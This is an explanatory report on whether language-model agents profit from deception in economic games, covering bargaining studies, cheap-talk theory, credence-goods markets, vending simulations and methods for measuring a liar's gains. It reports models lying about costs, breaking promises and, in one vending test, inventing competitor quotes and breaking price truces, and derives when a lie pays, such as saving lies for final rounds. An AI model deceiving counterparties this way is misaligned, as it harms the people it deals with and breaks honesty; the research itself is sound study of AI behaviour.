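# Does deception pay for language-model agents in economic games?

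## Lies, games and winnings: what is being compared

A large language model is a program that produces text, and a developer can turn it into an agent by connecting that text to actions such as sending an email, placing an order or accepting a price. To learn how such agents behave when money is at stake, researchers have them play economic games, in which each player's payoff (money, points, or a share of the gains from a deal) depends on the choices of all the players. The players can usually write to one another, and many models send false messages. Whether those messages earn them more depends on how the game works, what counts as a lie, and whose winnings are being compared.

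### How a language model plays

Language models play these games through text. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a fairly typical game. The prompt gives the model a role, for example a market vendor with rice to sell, along with the rules, the lowest price the vendor should accept, and either the buyer's limit or the range from which the software drew that limit. The model replies with its reasoning, a message to the other side, and a move, normally a price offer. Buyer and seller move at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices. Otherwise, another round begins, and after six rounds without a deal both get nothing.

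The model keeps no money. Its payoff is a number that the software calculates from the moves, and this number affects the model's behaviour only because the prompt or earlier training directs the model towards it. For example, the prompt in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation, states that the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Erlei and Meub (2026) vary the objective in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They give some models no objective and instruct others to be selfish, to dislike inequality, or to care about everyone's total payoff. A finding that models lie for gain therefore partly reflects the wording of the prompt.

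The messages are usually cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and don't bind anyone. A vendor can write that the rice cost $1.70 and then accept $1.20 without penalty. So a lie can change the liar's payoff only through what the other players do after reading it.

### One bag of rice

A buyer's or seller's reservation price is the worst price they would accept rather than walk away. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a kilogram of rice. The seller can get $1 for it on the open market, and the buyer can get the same rice elsewhere for $2, so their reservation prices are $1 and $2. Both gain from trading at any price in between. The $1 gap is the surplus, the total gain from making the deal, and the agreed price determines how it is divided. At $1.50, the seller earns 50 cents more than on the open market and the buyer saves 50 cents, so each has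 a pie share, or fraction of the surplus, of one half.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain | Seller's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at $1.20 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $1.00 | 20% |
| Trade at $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 50% |
| Trade at $1.80 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1.00 | 80% |
| No trade | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |

When the price is between $1 and $2, whatever one side gains, the other loses, and their combined gain shrinks only if they fail to reach a deal. A seller who claims a cost of $1.70 hopes for a price near $1.80, but the buyer may hold out for less until the rounds run out, and then the dollar of surplus is lost. How tempting the claim is depends on what each side knows. When both sides know both limits, a false cost deceives nobody, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues also run the game with one side not knowing the other's limit, and with neither side knowing.

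### From bargains to eliminations

In games with public promises, players can deceive others by announcing one action and taking another, whereas two-party bargaining has one number to settle and one person to mislead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, use six classic games in which every player announces an action to the group and then privately chooses one, possibly a different one. One of the six is the public goods game. Suppose three players hold five tokens each, and the software doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. If all three announce five and give five, each ends with ten. If one announces five but gives nothing, that player ends with about 11.7 and the two who kept their word end with about 6.7. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use smaller, two-player games.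 The model picks A or B, then writes freely to its opponent, who picks last. In Matching Pennies, one of these games, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the model can win the round by misreporting its choice to an opponent who trusts it.

Medical and legal services are what economists call credence goods. The seller also diagnoses what the customer needs, and the customer often cannot tell afterwards whether a cheaper service would have been enough. Erlei and Meub's market has four experts and four consumers. Each consumer has a big or a small problem, with equal chance. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and cures either problem; a cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem. The experts post a price for each treatment, learn every consumer's true problem, and decide which treatment to give and what to charge. The consumers see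 only the prices, and they either choose an expert or leave the market with 1.6 points. A cure is worth 10 points to the consumer, who pays whether or not the treatment works. In the unregulated version, an expert can cheat by under-treatment (the cheap treatment for a big problem), over-treatment (the expensive one for a small problem) or over-charging (the high price for the cheap treatment). Experts can deceive consumers in all three ways without writing a false sentence, through the treatment they give or the price they charge.

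Simulations of businesses in a shared market run for much longer. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, handles complaints and pays a daily fee of $2. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location. They may trade or collaborate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. A model can lie to rivals, suppliers or customers, but lying is one of many influences on its final balance, along with pricing, stock and persistence.

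Elimination games are harsher, because players are knocked out until one wins. The best known to theorists is So Long Sucker, which Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950. Four players start with chips of their own colour, and the last one remaining wins. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of the endgame, holding many chips is not correlated with winning, and a player can win with no chips at all. Players do need temporary allies. Sharan (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, describes the game as one of coalitions, temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. In other elimination games, a player's reputation helps decide the outcome. *SocialGym* (2026), a suite of games for testing language models, includes a version of Survivor in which a jury votes on the finalists.

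### What counts as deception

In comparing payoffs, this report defines deception as a message or omission that leads another player to a false belief, usually to the sender's benefit. The definition does not depend on intent. Taylor and Bergen take this approach from research on animals, where a bird that feigns injury counts as deceptive regardless of its mental state. They call a model's output deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if a recipient trusted it and acted on it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly caution that words like "lying" and "honesty" are metaphors when applied to their agents.

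Researchers can seldom check what the other player came to believe, so most count attempts to deceive. A lie that nobody believes raises the liar's lie rate as much as a successful one. But the payoff depends as much on the other player's credulity, the readiness to accept claims one cannot check, as on the lie itself.

Deception can take three forms, which Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, calls fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. A rice seller who writes "I paid $1.70 for this" when the limit is $1 is fabricating. One who never mentions the limit is withholding information, which ordinary bargaining allows, but the omission becomes deceptive when it leaves the buyer with a false picture that the seller could have corrected. Pragmatic distortion falls between the two and means misleading someone with a true statement,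 such as a neighbour's price for a better grade of rice.

Bluffing is false or misleading play that the rules encourage. In Liar's Dice, one of the bluffing games in *SocialGym*, players make claims about dice that the others cannot see, and everyone knows that some of the claims are false. A bluff can still create a false belief, so it fits the definition of deception, but a high lie rate in this game may only mean that the model understands the game.

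An agent can break an agreement without having lied. For example, two vending businesses might agree on a minimum price, and one might undercut it a week later. If that firm planned the cut when it agreed, it lied, but if it changed course after a week of poor sales, it only broke its word. Real transcripts contain both kinds of behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a single model that invented competitors' quotes, broke price truces and paid out very little in refunds. The invented quotes are lies, while the truces involved lies only if the model already planned to break them when it agreed. A missing refund is deception only if the model's messages gave the customer reason to expect one.

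The remaining case is plain error. A model may misread its own price limit or get a sum wrong, and then send a false message that doesn't benefit it. Taylor and Bergen distinguish such mistakes from deception. As a control, they included a game in which every outcome pays zero, so a model can gain nothing by misreporting its choice. Mismatches between choice and message in that game give a rough idea of how much mismatch comes from noise.

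### How researchers detect it

The simplest check compares a promise with the later action. Shi and colleagues record a lie whenever the action differs from the announcement, so nobody has to interpret messages or make a judgement. This also counts cases that few people would call deceit, such as a player giving more than it promised. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, which means they measured willingness to depart from a stated commitment that the model had not chosen. Taylor and Bergen let the model write its own message, which is closer to ordinary lying but requires someone to interpret the message. A human rater and a language model labelled the messages separately and disagreed on 846 of 12,960 trials, which is good agreement by the usual standard (a kappa of 0.898, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Their method counts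 only explicit mismatches, so it misses misleading hints and silence.

Where researchers set the facts, they can compare a claim with the known truth, such as the seller's real limit, the dice under the cup or the consumer's actual problem. This comparison gives strong evidence that a statement is false, but it cannot distinguish a lie from an error. It also cannot test statements that have no truth value. For example, Miceli-Barone and colleagues show a seller whose limit was $1.29 offering the goods at $1.95 as a "fair price", a description that no record of the facts can refute.

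Comparing a model's private reasoning with its public message comes nearest to showing that it planned a deception. In Shi's thesis, models write a private plan, then a public announcement, and then act, so a plan to defect followed by a promise to cooperate is easy to spot. But the plan may not reveal the deception. In one of Shi's simulations, some fabrications first appeared when the model wrote the message, after an innocent plan, and Shi and colleagues found that when models broke promises, their reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it. Shi also reviews evidence that written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer. Checking only the messages, on the other hand, misses the deception when a plan clearly states that the model will keep a discovery to itself and no message follows.

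To assess behavior that mechanical rules can't, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads and scores transcripts. The judge in *Used Car Salesbots?* is given the whole conversation and both true limits, and rates honesty from 0 to 4. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true statements 1, withholding 2, openness while still pursuing one's own interest 3, and full help even against one's own interest 4. This scale captures half-truths that the other checks miss, but its averages are harder to interpret. A mean of 1 could come from a model that misleads in every game, or from one that lies in half its games and withholds in the rest, and these habits might affect price quite differently. The judge can also make mistakes, and the one used in this study, GPT-5.2, was among the five models being tested.

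Lie rates also need a stated unit. A seller who sends six messages in a game, one of them false, has a lie rate of 17% per message and 100% per game. Shi and colleagues report rates per opportunity as well as a rate per scenario, because some games offer few chances to profit from a broken promise, and a low count in those games is weak evidence of restraint.

### Three questions about winnings

"Does deception pay?" can mean "Do liars win?" Answering that question means comparing players' lie rates with their payoffs to see whether heavy deceivers, the players with the highest lie rates in a game, earn more than the field average, the mean payoff of all players in that game. This comparison shows who wins but not why. A more capable model may both bargain better and lie more, in which case it would have won without lying.

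Lying helps a player if the player earns more than it would have earned by being honest in the same position. A league table can't show this, because a player that lies often can finish last even though its lies helped, if it set bad prices all year. To isolate the effect, researchers have to change the lying and keep everything else the same. Shi and colleagues partly do this by calculating, for every broken promise, what the player gained or lost compared with keeping it. The calculation assumes that all the other players do exactly what they announced, and no other models take part, so it gives the value of a lie told to players who keep their own word.

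Deception can raise the deceiver's earnings while lowering the group's total. In Erlei and Meub's market, an expert who gives the cheap treatment for a big problem, at an unchanged price, saves 4 points, but the consumer loses a cure worth 10, so together they are 6 points worse off. An expert who instead overcharges by 4 points for a small problem also gains 4, but the consumer loses only 4, so the total doesn't change. Shi and colleagues sort broken promises on the same two scales, calling one "selfish" if it enriches the breaker at the group's expense and "win-win" if it enriches the breaker and leaves the group no worse off. In an elimination game with a single winner, the total is fixed before play begins, so only the questions about the liar's own result remain.

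## When theory says a lie should pay

When messages cost nothing to send, speakers can easily lie, and sensible listeners know this. Economists have worked out what happens if speakers lie whenever it helps them and listeners expect them to. Human and machine players may do neither, but the theory gives a baseline for judging their behavior.

### When a listener should believe cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, start with a worker, Sally, and a firm, Rayco, that has two jobs to fill. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two equally likely. In their first example, an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would struggle in the demanding one. She and Rayco want the same match, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. In the second example the demanding job pays better, and Sally wants it whatever her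 ability:

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Low | Sally 2, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

If Rayco believed what Sally said, a low-ability Sally could claim high ability and earn 2 instead of 1. Rayco foresees this and ignores her claim. Based on its own 50-50 guess about her ability, it expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it gives her the undemanding one. The low-ability Sally gains nothing from being willing to lie, and the high-ability Sally loses 2 points because Rayco can't tell her true claim from a false one.

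*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk can inform a listener only if speakers with different information want different responses. A rice vendor doesn't meet this condition, because whether the lowest price they will accept is $1 or $1.70, they want the buyer to think it is high. A rational buyer therefore learns nothing from "I paid $1.70 for this".

Most situations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. Suppose Sally's ability is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and she would like Rayco to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. She can't credibly report an exact figure. If Rayco took figures at face value, she would add 0.1, and if Rayco subtracted 0.1 to correct for that, she would add 0.2. But she can credibly say "low" or "high", where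 "low" means anything below 0.3. Rayco then assumes the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is 0.2, she would like Rayco to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". The boundary is 0.3 because at that ability she would like Rayco to believe 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65.

If *b* is the amount by which Sally wants to exaggerate, the same reasoning makes each range 4*b* wider than the one below it. There is room for three ranges when *b* is 0.05, two when it is 0.1, and only one when it is 0.25 or more, in which case her message carries no information. Rayco therefore gets vaguer messages as their interests diverge, but it is never deceived in this model, because it knows what each word means.

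Sometimes a speaker can prove a claim, for example with a receipt. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates models of this kind, in which people can withhold information but not lie, from cheap-talk models. When sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the one with the best goods does so, the next best does the same to avoid being lumped in with the rest, and so on. As Sobel explains, a rational buyer ends up treating silence as a sign of the worst quality, so the seller gains nothing by withholding information.

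These results depend on the listener thinking about the speaker's motives. Suppose instead that Rayco believes Sally with probability *p* and otherwise ignores her. In the second example, a low-ability Sally now earns 1 + *p* on average if she lies and 1 if she tells the truth. Since the message is free and she never meets Rayco again, she gains by lying even when *p* is small. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) models financial advice in which the adviser doesn't know how sophisticated the investor is. People seem to fall somewhere in the middle. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers only partly discounted a biased expert's recommendation, and most participants showed some reluctance to lie.

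### Bargaining with private limits

Theory predicts that a bargainer who knows more than the other side will take most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The first is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which they credit to Samuelson's *Bargaining under asymmetric information* (1984). A vendor who knows that the buyer's limit is $2 can name a final price of $1.95, and a buyer who believes it is final does better to accept a 5-cent gain than to walk away. The second is strategic delay, which they credit to Grossman and Perry's *Sequential Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (1986). When waiting is costly, a vendor with a limit of $1.70 loses less by holding out than one with a limit of $1, who has more profit at stake. Holding out can therefore make a vendor's claim to have a high limit credible when words alone can't.

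Neither route requires a false statement. The informed side gains by knowing where to set the price and being able to refuse anything worse, so a large share of the pie wouldn't show that its lies had worked. The prediction also depends on the rules. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game, both sides make offers simultaneously and can delay without penalty until the last round, so neither route is fully open. Contrary to the prediction, their informed models earned less than the uninformed ones.

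When both sides have private limits, each has a reason to shade its offer. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a single round of sealed offers, with the midpoint pricing that Miceli-Barone and colleagues also use. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives the solution when each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. A seller with limit *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with limit *b* bids 2*b*/3 + 1/12. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy if the other keeps the same one.

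A seller with a limit of 30 cents therefore asks for 45. A buyer with a limit of 60 cents bids about 48, and they trade at about 47. But a buyer with a limit of 50 cents bids only about 42, so they don't trade and lose the 20-cent surplus. In general, a buyer and seller trade only when the surplus is at least 25 cents. Bargainers who follow these strategies realise 84% of the possible gains.

For the 30-cent seller, the average profit works out as follows:

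| What the two sides do | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|
| Both offer their true limits | 12.3 cents |
| Only the buyer shades | 7.6 cents |
| Both shade | 10.1 cents |

Against a buyer who shades, the seller earns a third more by shading too. But this seller would earn even more if both were honest, and so would buyers and sellers on average. Each player can therefore gain by misstating a limit, even though the pair earns less when both do it. Shading also isn't necessarily deception, because a rational buyer who sees an asking price of 45 cents can work out that the seller's true limit is 30.

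Better rules can't remove this loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the two sides can't be sure a worthwhile trade exists, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure that gives both a reason to be honest will complete every worthwhile trade. Ausubel and colleagues' proof shows why. One sure way to make honesty each side's best policy is to pay each of them the whole gain from the trade. But the trade produces that gain only once, and the most the procedure could charge the two sides for taking part wouldn't cover the shortfall.

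The theorem doesn't apply when every possible buyer values the goods at least as highly as every possible seller. In the rice game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, sellers' limits range from $1.20 to $2.10 and buyers' from $2.10 to $3.00. Every pair could trade at $2.10, so a failed deal in that game reflects how the players bargained.

Competition also reduces the loss. Ausubel and colleagues cite a model with many buyers and sellers in which having ten times as many traders cuts misreporting to roughly a tenth and waste to roughly a hundredth. Farrell and Rabin report an experiment in which bargainers who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than the theoretical maximum. They took this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would earn them more.

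### How unverifiable quality empties a market

Sellers can also mislead buyers about their goods. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) considers used cars whose quality only the owner knows. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to be sold.

Suppose the price is 1. Owners keep any car that is better than 1, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, and nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners also withdraw cars better than 0.75, and the average car on offer is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the cars that owners will sell are worth on average at most three quarters of it to buyers, so no car sells. If neither side could tell good cars from bad, all the cars could sell, with an average gain of half a unit per car.

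Buyers can't rely on a seller's claim that a car is good, because owners of bad cars would say the same thing. Akerlof argues that dishonesty therefore does harm beyond the money cheated buyers lose, because it also drives out honest trade. He also points out that when buyers judge goods by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A single seller can profit by passing off a bad car while the other sellers bear most of the loss from the lower average, but only as long as buyers still expect to find good cars.

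The market doesn't always collapse. By the condition that Ausubel and colleagues derive, trade in the car example becomes possible if buyers value cars at twice what owners do. The medical-style market that Erlei and Meub built for language models is less likely to collapse. A consumer who always expects the cheap treatment can expect a cure half the time, which is worth 5 points on average. Since leaving the market is worth 1.6 points, that consumer will pay up to 3.4, and the cheap treatment costs the expert only 2. Trade can survive, but at a much lower price than the 8.4 points a consumer would pay for a certain cure.

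### What a lie costs later

So far the players have met only once. If they meet again, a lie can cost the liar future business. Suppose that a lie gains *g* once, that partners detect it with probability *q*, and that detection costs the liar *L* in each of the *r* rounds that remain. The expected cost is *q* × *L* × *r*, so the lie pays on average if

*g* > *q* × *L* × *r*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *L* gives the break-even point, *r* = *g* / (*q* × *L*). With *g* = 10, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 4, the lie breaks even with five rounds left. If three partners hear of the lie and each withdraws business worth 4 a round, *L* is 12 and the break-even point falls to about 1.7 rounds.

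| Rounds left | Average net gain, one partner reacts | Average net gain, three partners react |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +4 |
| 2 | +6 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −20 |
| 8 | −6 | −38 |

This simplified calculation treats each lie separately and assumes that partners find out immediately or never. It also assumes a fixed number of rounds, but an uncertain ending is easy to include. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, four more rounds are expected, and with one partner the expected cost is 8, so the lie pays at any stage of the game. At 90%, nine more rounds are expected, the cost rises to 18, and the lie loses money.

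The future loss *L* can come from retaliation. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two partners each choose high or low effort. Each earns 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner earns 5 and the other 8. In a single round, a promise to work hard is worthless, because low effort is better for each partner whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, and each works hard only until the other breaks a promise, then breaking a promise gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 in every later round. If detection is certain, the gain and loss cancel out when one round remains after the broken promise.

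The threat is believable because once one partner has stopped working hard, low effort is the other's best reply. Farrell and Rabin apply the same idea to two firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. They add that a firm would want its rival to restrict output even if it planned to cheat, so an offer to collude is little evidence that the firm will keep its word.

*L* can also come from lost partners. A buyer who stops trusting one vendor can switch to another and loses almost nothing if the new vendor's terms are similar. Retaliation between two partners, by contrast, makes both poorer. When former partners also warn others, the liar loses business with players it never deceived, as in the three-partner example.

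### What changes the answer

In a known last round, *r* is zero, so lying carries no penalty and any lie that gains something pays. If everyone expects broken promises in that round whatever happens before it, lying in the second-last round loses no future cooperation, and that round effectively becomes the last. Repeating this argument for each earlier round implies that fully rational players in the effort game break their promises from the start. People don't seem to play this way. Farrell and Rabin cite evidence that, for moderate stakes, people in such games want to cooperate if the other player does.

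Anonymity has a similar effect. If partners discover a lie but don't know who told it, they can't withdraw business from that player in particular. They may become wary of everyone, which hurts honest players too. Reputation systems are meant to prevent this by linking each player's name to a record of past behavior, and researchers have tried them on language models in simulated markets.

Without enforcement, lost business is the only penalty. A court or a platform could add a fine *F* for every lie it detects, and the condition would become *g* > *q* × (*L* × *r* + *F*). With the figures above, a fine of 20 is just enough to stop a last-round lie from paying.

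Credulous partners are more likely to believe the lie, which raises its average gain, and less likely to check it, which lowers *q*. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even point in the one-partner example moves from 5 rounds to 25.

When prizes depend on rank, points matter only relative to other players' points. Suppose a lie takes 10 points from a rival and gives them to the liar, and every later deal would have been worth 4 points to each side. In a two-player contest where only finishing ahead matters, the lie moves the gap by 20 points in the liar's favor. If the victim then refuses to deal, both sides lose 4 points a round and the gap stays the same, so refusing to deal doesn't punish the liar when there are only two players.

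Suppose three partners all stop dealing with the liar but keep trading with one another. The liar then loses 12 points a round and each partner loses 4, so the liar falls behind each of them by 8 a round. Measured by the average gap between the liar and each partner, the lie breaks even at 2.5 rounds against the two bystanders and at 5 against the victim, compared with 1.7 when only the liar's own points matter. If only first place counts, a player who is well behind may reasonably tell a lie that loses points on average, as long as it improves the chance of winning.

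### Predictions for experiments

Researchers can test this reasoning by changing one feature of a game and keeping the rest the same:

- In one-off bargaining, a seller's unsupported claims about cost shouldn't change the price that a rational buyer pays. If inserting a false claim does raise the price, the buyer is credulous.
- Worthwhile trades should fail more often when the possible limits of buyers and sellers overlap than when a single price would suit every pair.
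- Broken promises should be more common when players know which round is the last than when the game could always continue.
- The same lie should cost the liar more when players keep their names between rounds and can warn one another.
- Lying should be more attractive when the prize goes to the top finisher than when each player keeps what it earns.

Under the break-even condition, the timing of lies matters as well as their number. In a 20-round game with one partner and the figures above, a lie loses money on average in the first 14 rounds, breaks even in round 15 and pays only in the last five. An agent that lies often, and just as readily in every round, could therefore finish behind an honest player, while one that saved its lies for the last five rounds would finish ahead.

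## Measuring a liar's winnings against the field average

A final balance of $90 can be good in one game and poor in another, so researchers compare it with what the other players earned. They can do this in several ways, which sometimes give different answers about whether a liar did better than the others. None of these comparisons shows what the liar would have earned by being honest.

### Formulas for relative payoff

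Let *x* be one player's payoff, *n* the number of players and *M* the field average, including the player itself. The simplest measure is the gap between the two:

*x* − *M*

Because *x* is part of *M*, a player that does well also raises its own benchmark. To avoid this, researchers can use *O*, the mean payoff of the other players. All the payoffs add up to *nM*, so *O* = (*nM* − *x*) / (*n* − 1), which gives

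*x* − *O* = *n* / (*n* − 1) × (*x* − *M*)

The gap to the others' mean is twice the gap to the field average with two players, and a third larger with four. The two gaps always have the same sign, so either one shows whether a player beat the field. The gap to the field average is convenient for describing a whole game, because the players' gaps add up to zero. The gap to the others' mean is better for comparing games of different sizes. A player that finishes $12 ahead of every rival is $12 ahead of the others' mean in any game, but only $6 above the field average with two players and $9 above it with four.

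When only first place counts, the usual measure is the win rate minus 1/*n*, since *n* equally good players would each win 1/*n* of their games. Many leaderboards turn wins into ratings instead. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes the Elo system, in which a player rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%.

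In two-party bargaining, the equivalent measure is an agent's share of the pie minus one half. It puts a bargain over $1 and a bargain over $1,000 on the same scale, but an even split is a fair benchmark only if the two roles are equally strong. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran negotiations between 13 language models. For their price-haggling game, they estimated with a statistical model that one role gets roughly 60% of the surplus even when both sides are equally skilled. Every language model played both roles against every opponent, which cancels out this advantage.

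A win rate ignores the size of wins and losses. Suppose a player wins three four-player games by finishing $10 above the field average, then finishes $60 below it in the fourth. Its win rate is 75%, three times the benchmark, but on average it finishes $7.50 below the field. A liar might produce this pattern if its partners usually believe it but occasionally all desert it.

Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, found a milder disagreement between win rate and score in a four-player card game with auctions and bluffing. TrackerAgent, a hand-written program, won 53.6% of its games. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 44.9% but had the higher median score, 3,930 points to 3,550. The two faced different opponents, because the program didn't play in the games between language models.

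### A liar that finishes behind and still gains

Suppose four players end a game with $140, $100, $90 and $70, and that C, the player with $90, lied throughout. The researchers then replay the game with C honest:

| Player | Balance when C lies | Balance when C is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A | $140 | $142 |
| B | $100 | $104 |
| C | $90 | $80 |
| D | $70 | $74 |
| Field average | $100 | $100 |
| C's gap to the field average | −$10 | −$20 |

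C earned less than the field average, but it would have earned another $10 less if it had been honest. It is a weak player, and lying closed half the gap between its honest earnings and the average. C finishes third whether or not it lies, so its rank doesn't show the gain.

The two comparisons are linked:

gap when lying = gap when honest + liar's own gain − change in the field average

In the example, this is −10 = −20 + 10 − 0. The field average doesn't change because the players share $400 in both versions. If C's lies had instead destroyed some trade, the other three might have had $360 between them in the honest version. The field average in that version would have been $110 and C's gap −$30. Lying would still have earned C only $10, but it would have moved C $20 closer to the average, because the others' losses would have lowered the average by $10. The $20 matters more in a contest,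 while a player that keeps its winnings is better off by only $10.

A single replay isn't reliable evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose C's final balance has a standard deviation of $20 across runs. With ten lying and ten honest runs, the margin of error on the difference in average balance is about $18, which is too wide to detect a $10 gain. With 100 runs of each, it falls to less than $6.

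### Why comparing winners with losers misleads

Without replays, researchers often compare the payoffs of players that lied with those of players that didn't. Differences in skill can distort this comparison. Suppose a strong model earns $120 a game and a weak one $80, whether or not they lie. The strong model lies in 80% of its games and the weak one in 20%. If both play equally often, games with lies pay $112 on average and games without lies $88. Lying appears to add $24 a game, even though it doesn't change what either model earns.

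Losing can also cause lying. A business that is about to run out of money may invent a competitor's quote because it has little left to lose, and its poor result then makes lying look unprofitable. In *Cattle Trade*, players can bluff by making face-down offers of worthless cards, which works if the opponent accepts without looking. Müller and Müller describe a game in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made a worthless offer after spending all its money, and its opponent could beat the offer with 10 coins. A simple count of worthless offers might treat this as a bluff that led to a loss, even though the model had already run out of money when it made the offer.

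Players that survive longer have more chances to lie. If everyone lies once every ten turns, a player that lasts 50 turns tells five lies and a player eliminated after ten turns tells one. Survivors therefore tell the most lies even if lying makes no difference. Dividing by the number of turns corrects for this, unless later turns offer more temptation to lie. Survival also affects averages over time. Müller and Müller warn that their figures for players' wealth late in the game cover only the games still running, which tend to have more money in circulation.

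Averages that include only completed deals leave out the deals that lying prevented. In the rice example, the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2. An honest seller who trades at $1.50 in all ten games earns 50 cents a game. A lying seller who gets $1.80 in six games and no deal in the other four earns 80 cents per completed deal, but only 48 cents per game. Researchers can avoid this error by counting a failed deal as a gain of zero. The regression in which Zhu and colleagues relate lying to pie share covers only completed deals that benefited both sides, so it can't measure this loss.

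The field average also depends on how strong the players are. If A had ended with $180 in the four-player example, the average would have been $110, and C would have been $20 below it without doing anything differently. In *Cattle Trade*, the games were hardest for language models when two of their three opponents were copies of TrackerAgent. The effect can be small, though. *SocialGym*, the suite of social games, reports that recalculating each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents changed ratings by 8 Elo points on average, which shifts the expected score in an otherwise even match by about one percentage point.

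A liar's average winnings may depend most on how credulous its opponents are. Suppose a liar earns $120 against a credulous opponent and $80 against a wary one. Its average is $100 if half its opponents are credulous and $110 if three quarters are, so a researcher could make lying look more profitable by entering more copies of a credulous model. Some rating methods give no extra weight to copies. They treat the choice of which agent to enter as a game, and rate each agent against the mix of opponents that would be chosen in equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rock-paper-scissors example in which adding a second version of rock raises paper's simple average score but leaves all the equilibrium ratings at zero. For deception, reporting the liar's results against each kind of opponent separately is usually more informative.

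Finally, repeated games by one model aren't independent evidence. Suppose ten models play 20 games each, and any two results from the same model have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the 200 results by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so they carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. Players in the same match also affect one another's results. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares models on ten board games, accounts for this by estimating uncertainty from whole matches, drawing them at random and recalculating the scores 5,000 times for each game.

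### Designs that isolate the effect of lying

The most direct solution is to choose at random the games in which a player is instructed to be honest. The player's skill, opponents and luck will then be alike on average in games with and without the instruction, so a difference in payoff reflects the instruction.

Researchers can't force a language model to lie or to tell the truth, but they can run the same model with and without permission to lie. Suppose it lies in 60% of games with permission and 10% without, and earns $5 more on average with permission. If the permission affects nothing except lying, the 50-point rise in the share of games with lies produced the extra $5, so lying in a game is worth about $10. But that assumption may fail, because a prompt that allows lies may also make the model bargain harder. A third prompt that asks for tough but honest bargaining would help separate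 the two effects.

Only one player in each game should receive the changed instruction. Giving every player permission to lie would instead measure how players fare when everyone may lie. The two results can differ, as they did in the sealed-offer bargaining model. In the four-player example, C's lies earned it $10 and cost the other three a combined $10. Comparing C with the honest players in the same game would count their losses as part of C's advantage.

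Researchers can reduce the role of luck by swapping one player and keeping everything else the same. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* does this with three simple game-playing programs, each of which plays the same games from the same starting setups, in the same seats and against the same opponents. The design would work equally well for comparing an honest and a lying version of one model.

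Researchers can also save a game just before a lie, then replay it from that point many times with the lie and many times with a truthful message. This measures the value of that single lie, including the effect of any lost trust, as long as the replays run to the end of the game. Replaying from the start measures the value of a general habit of lying, which may be quite different if the first lie works but repeated lying makes everyone suspicious.

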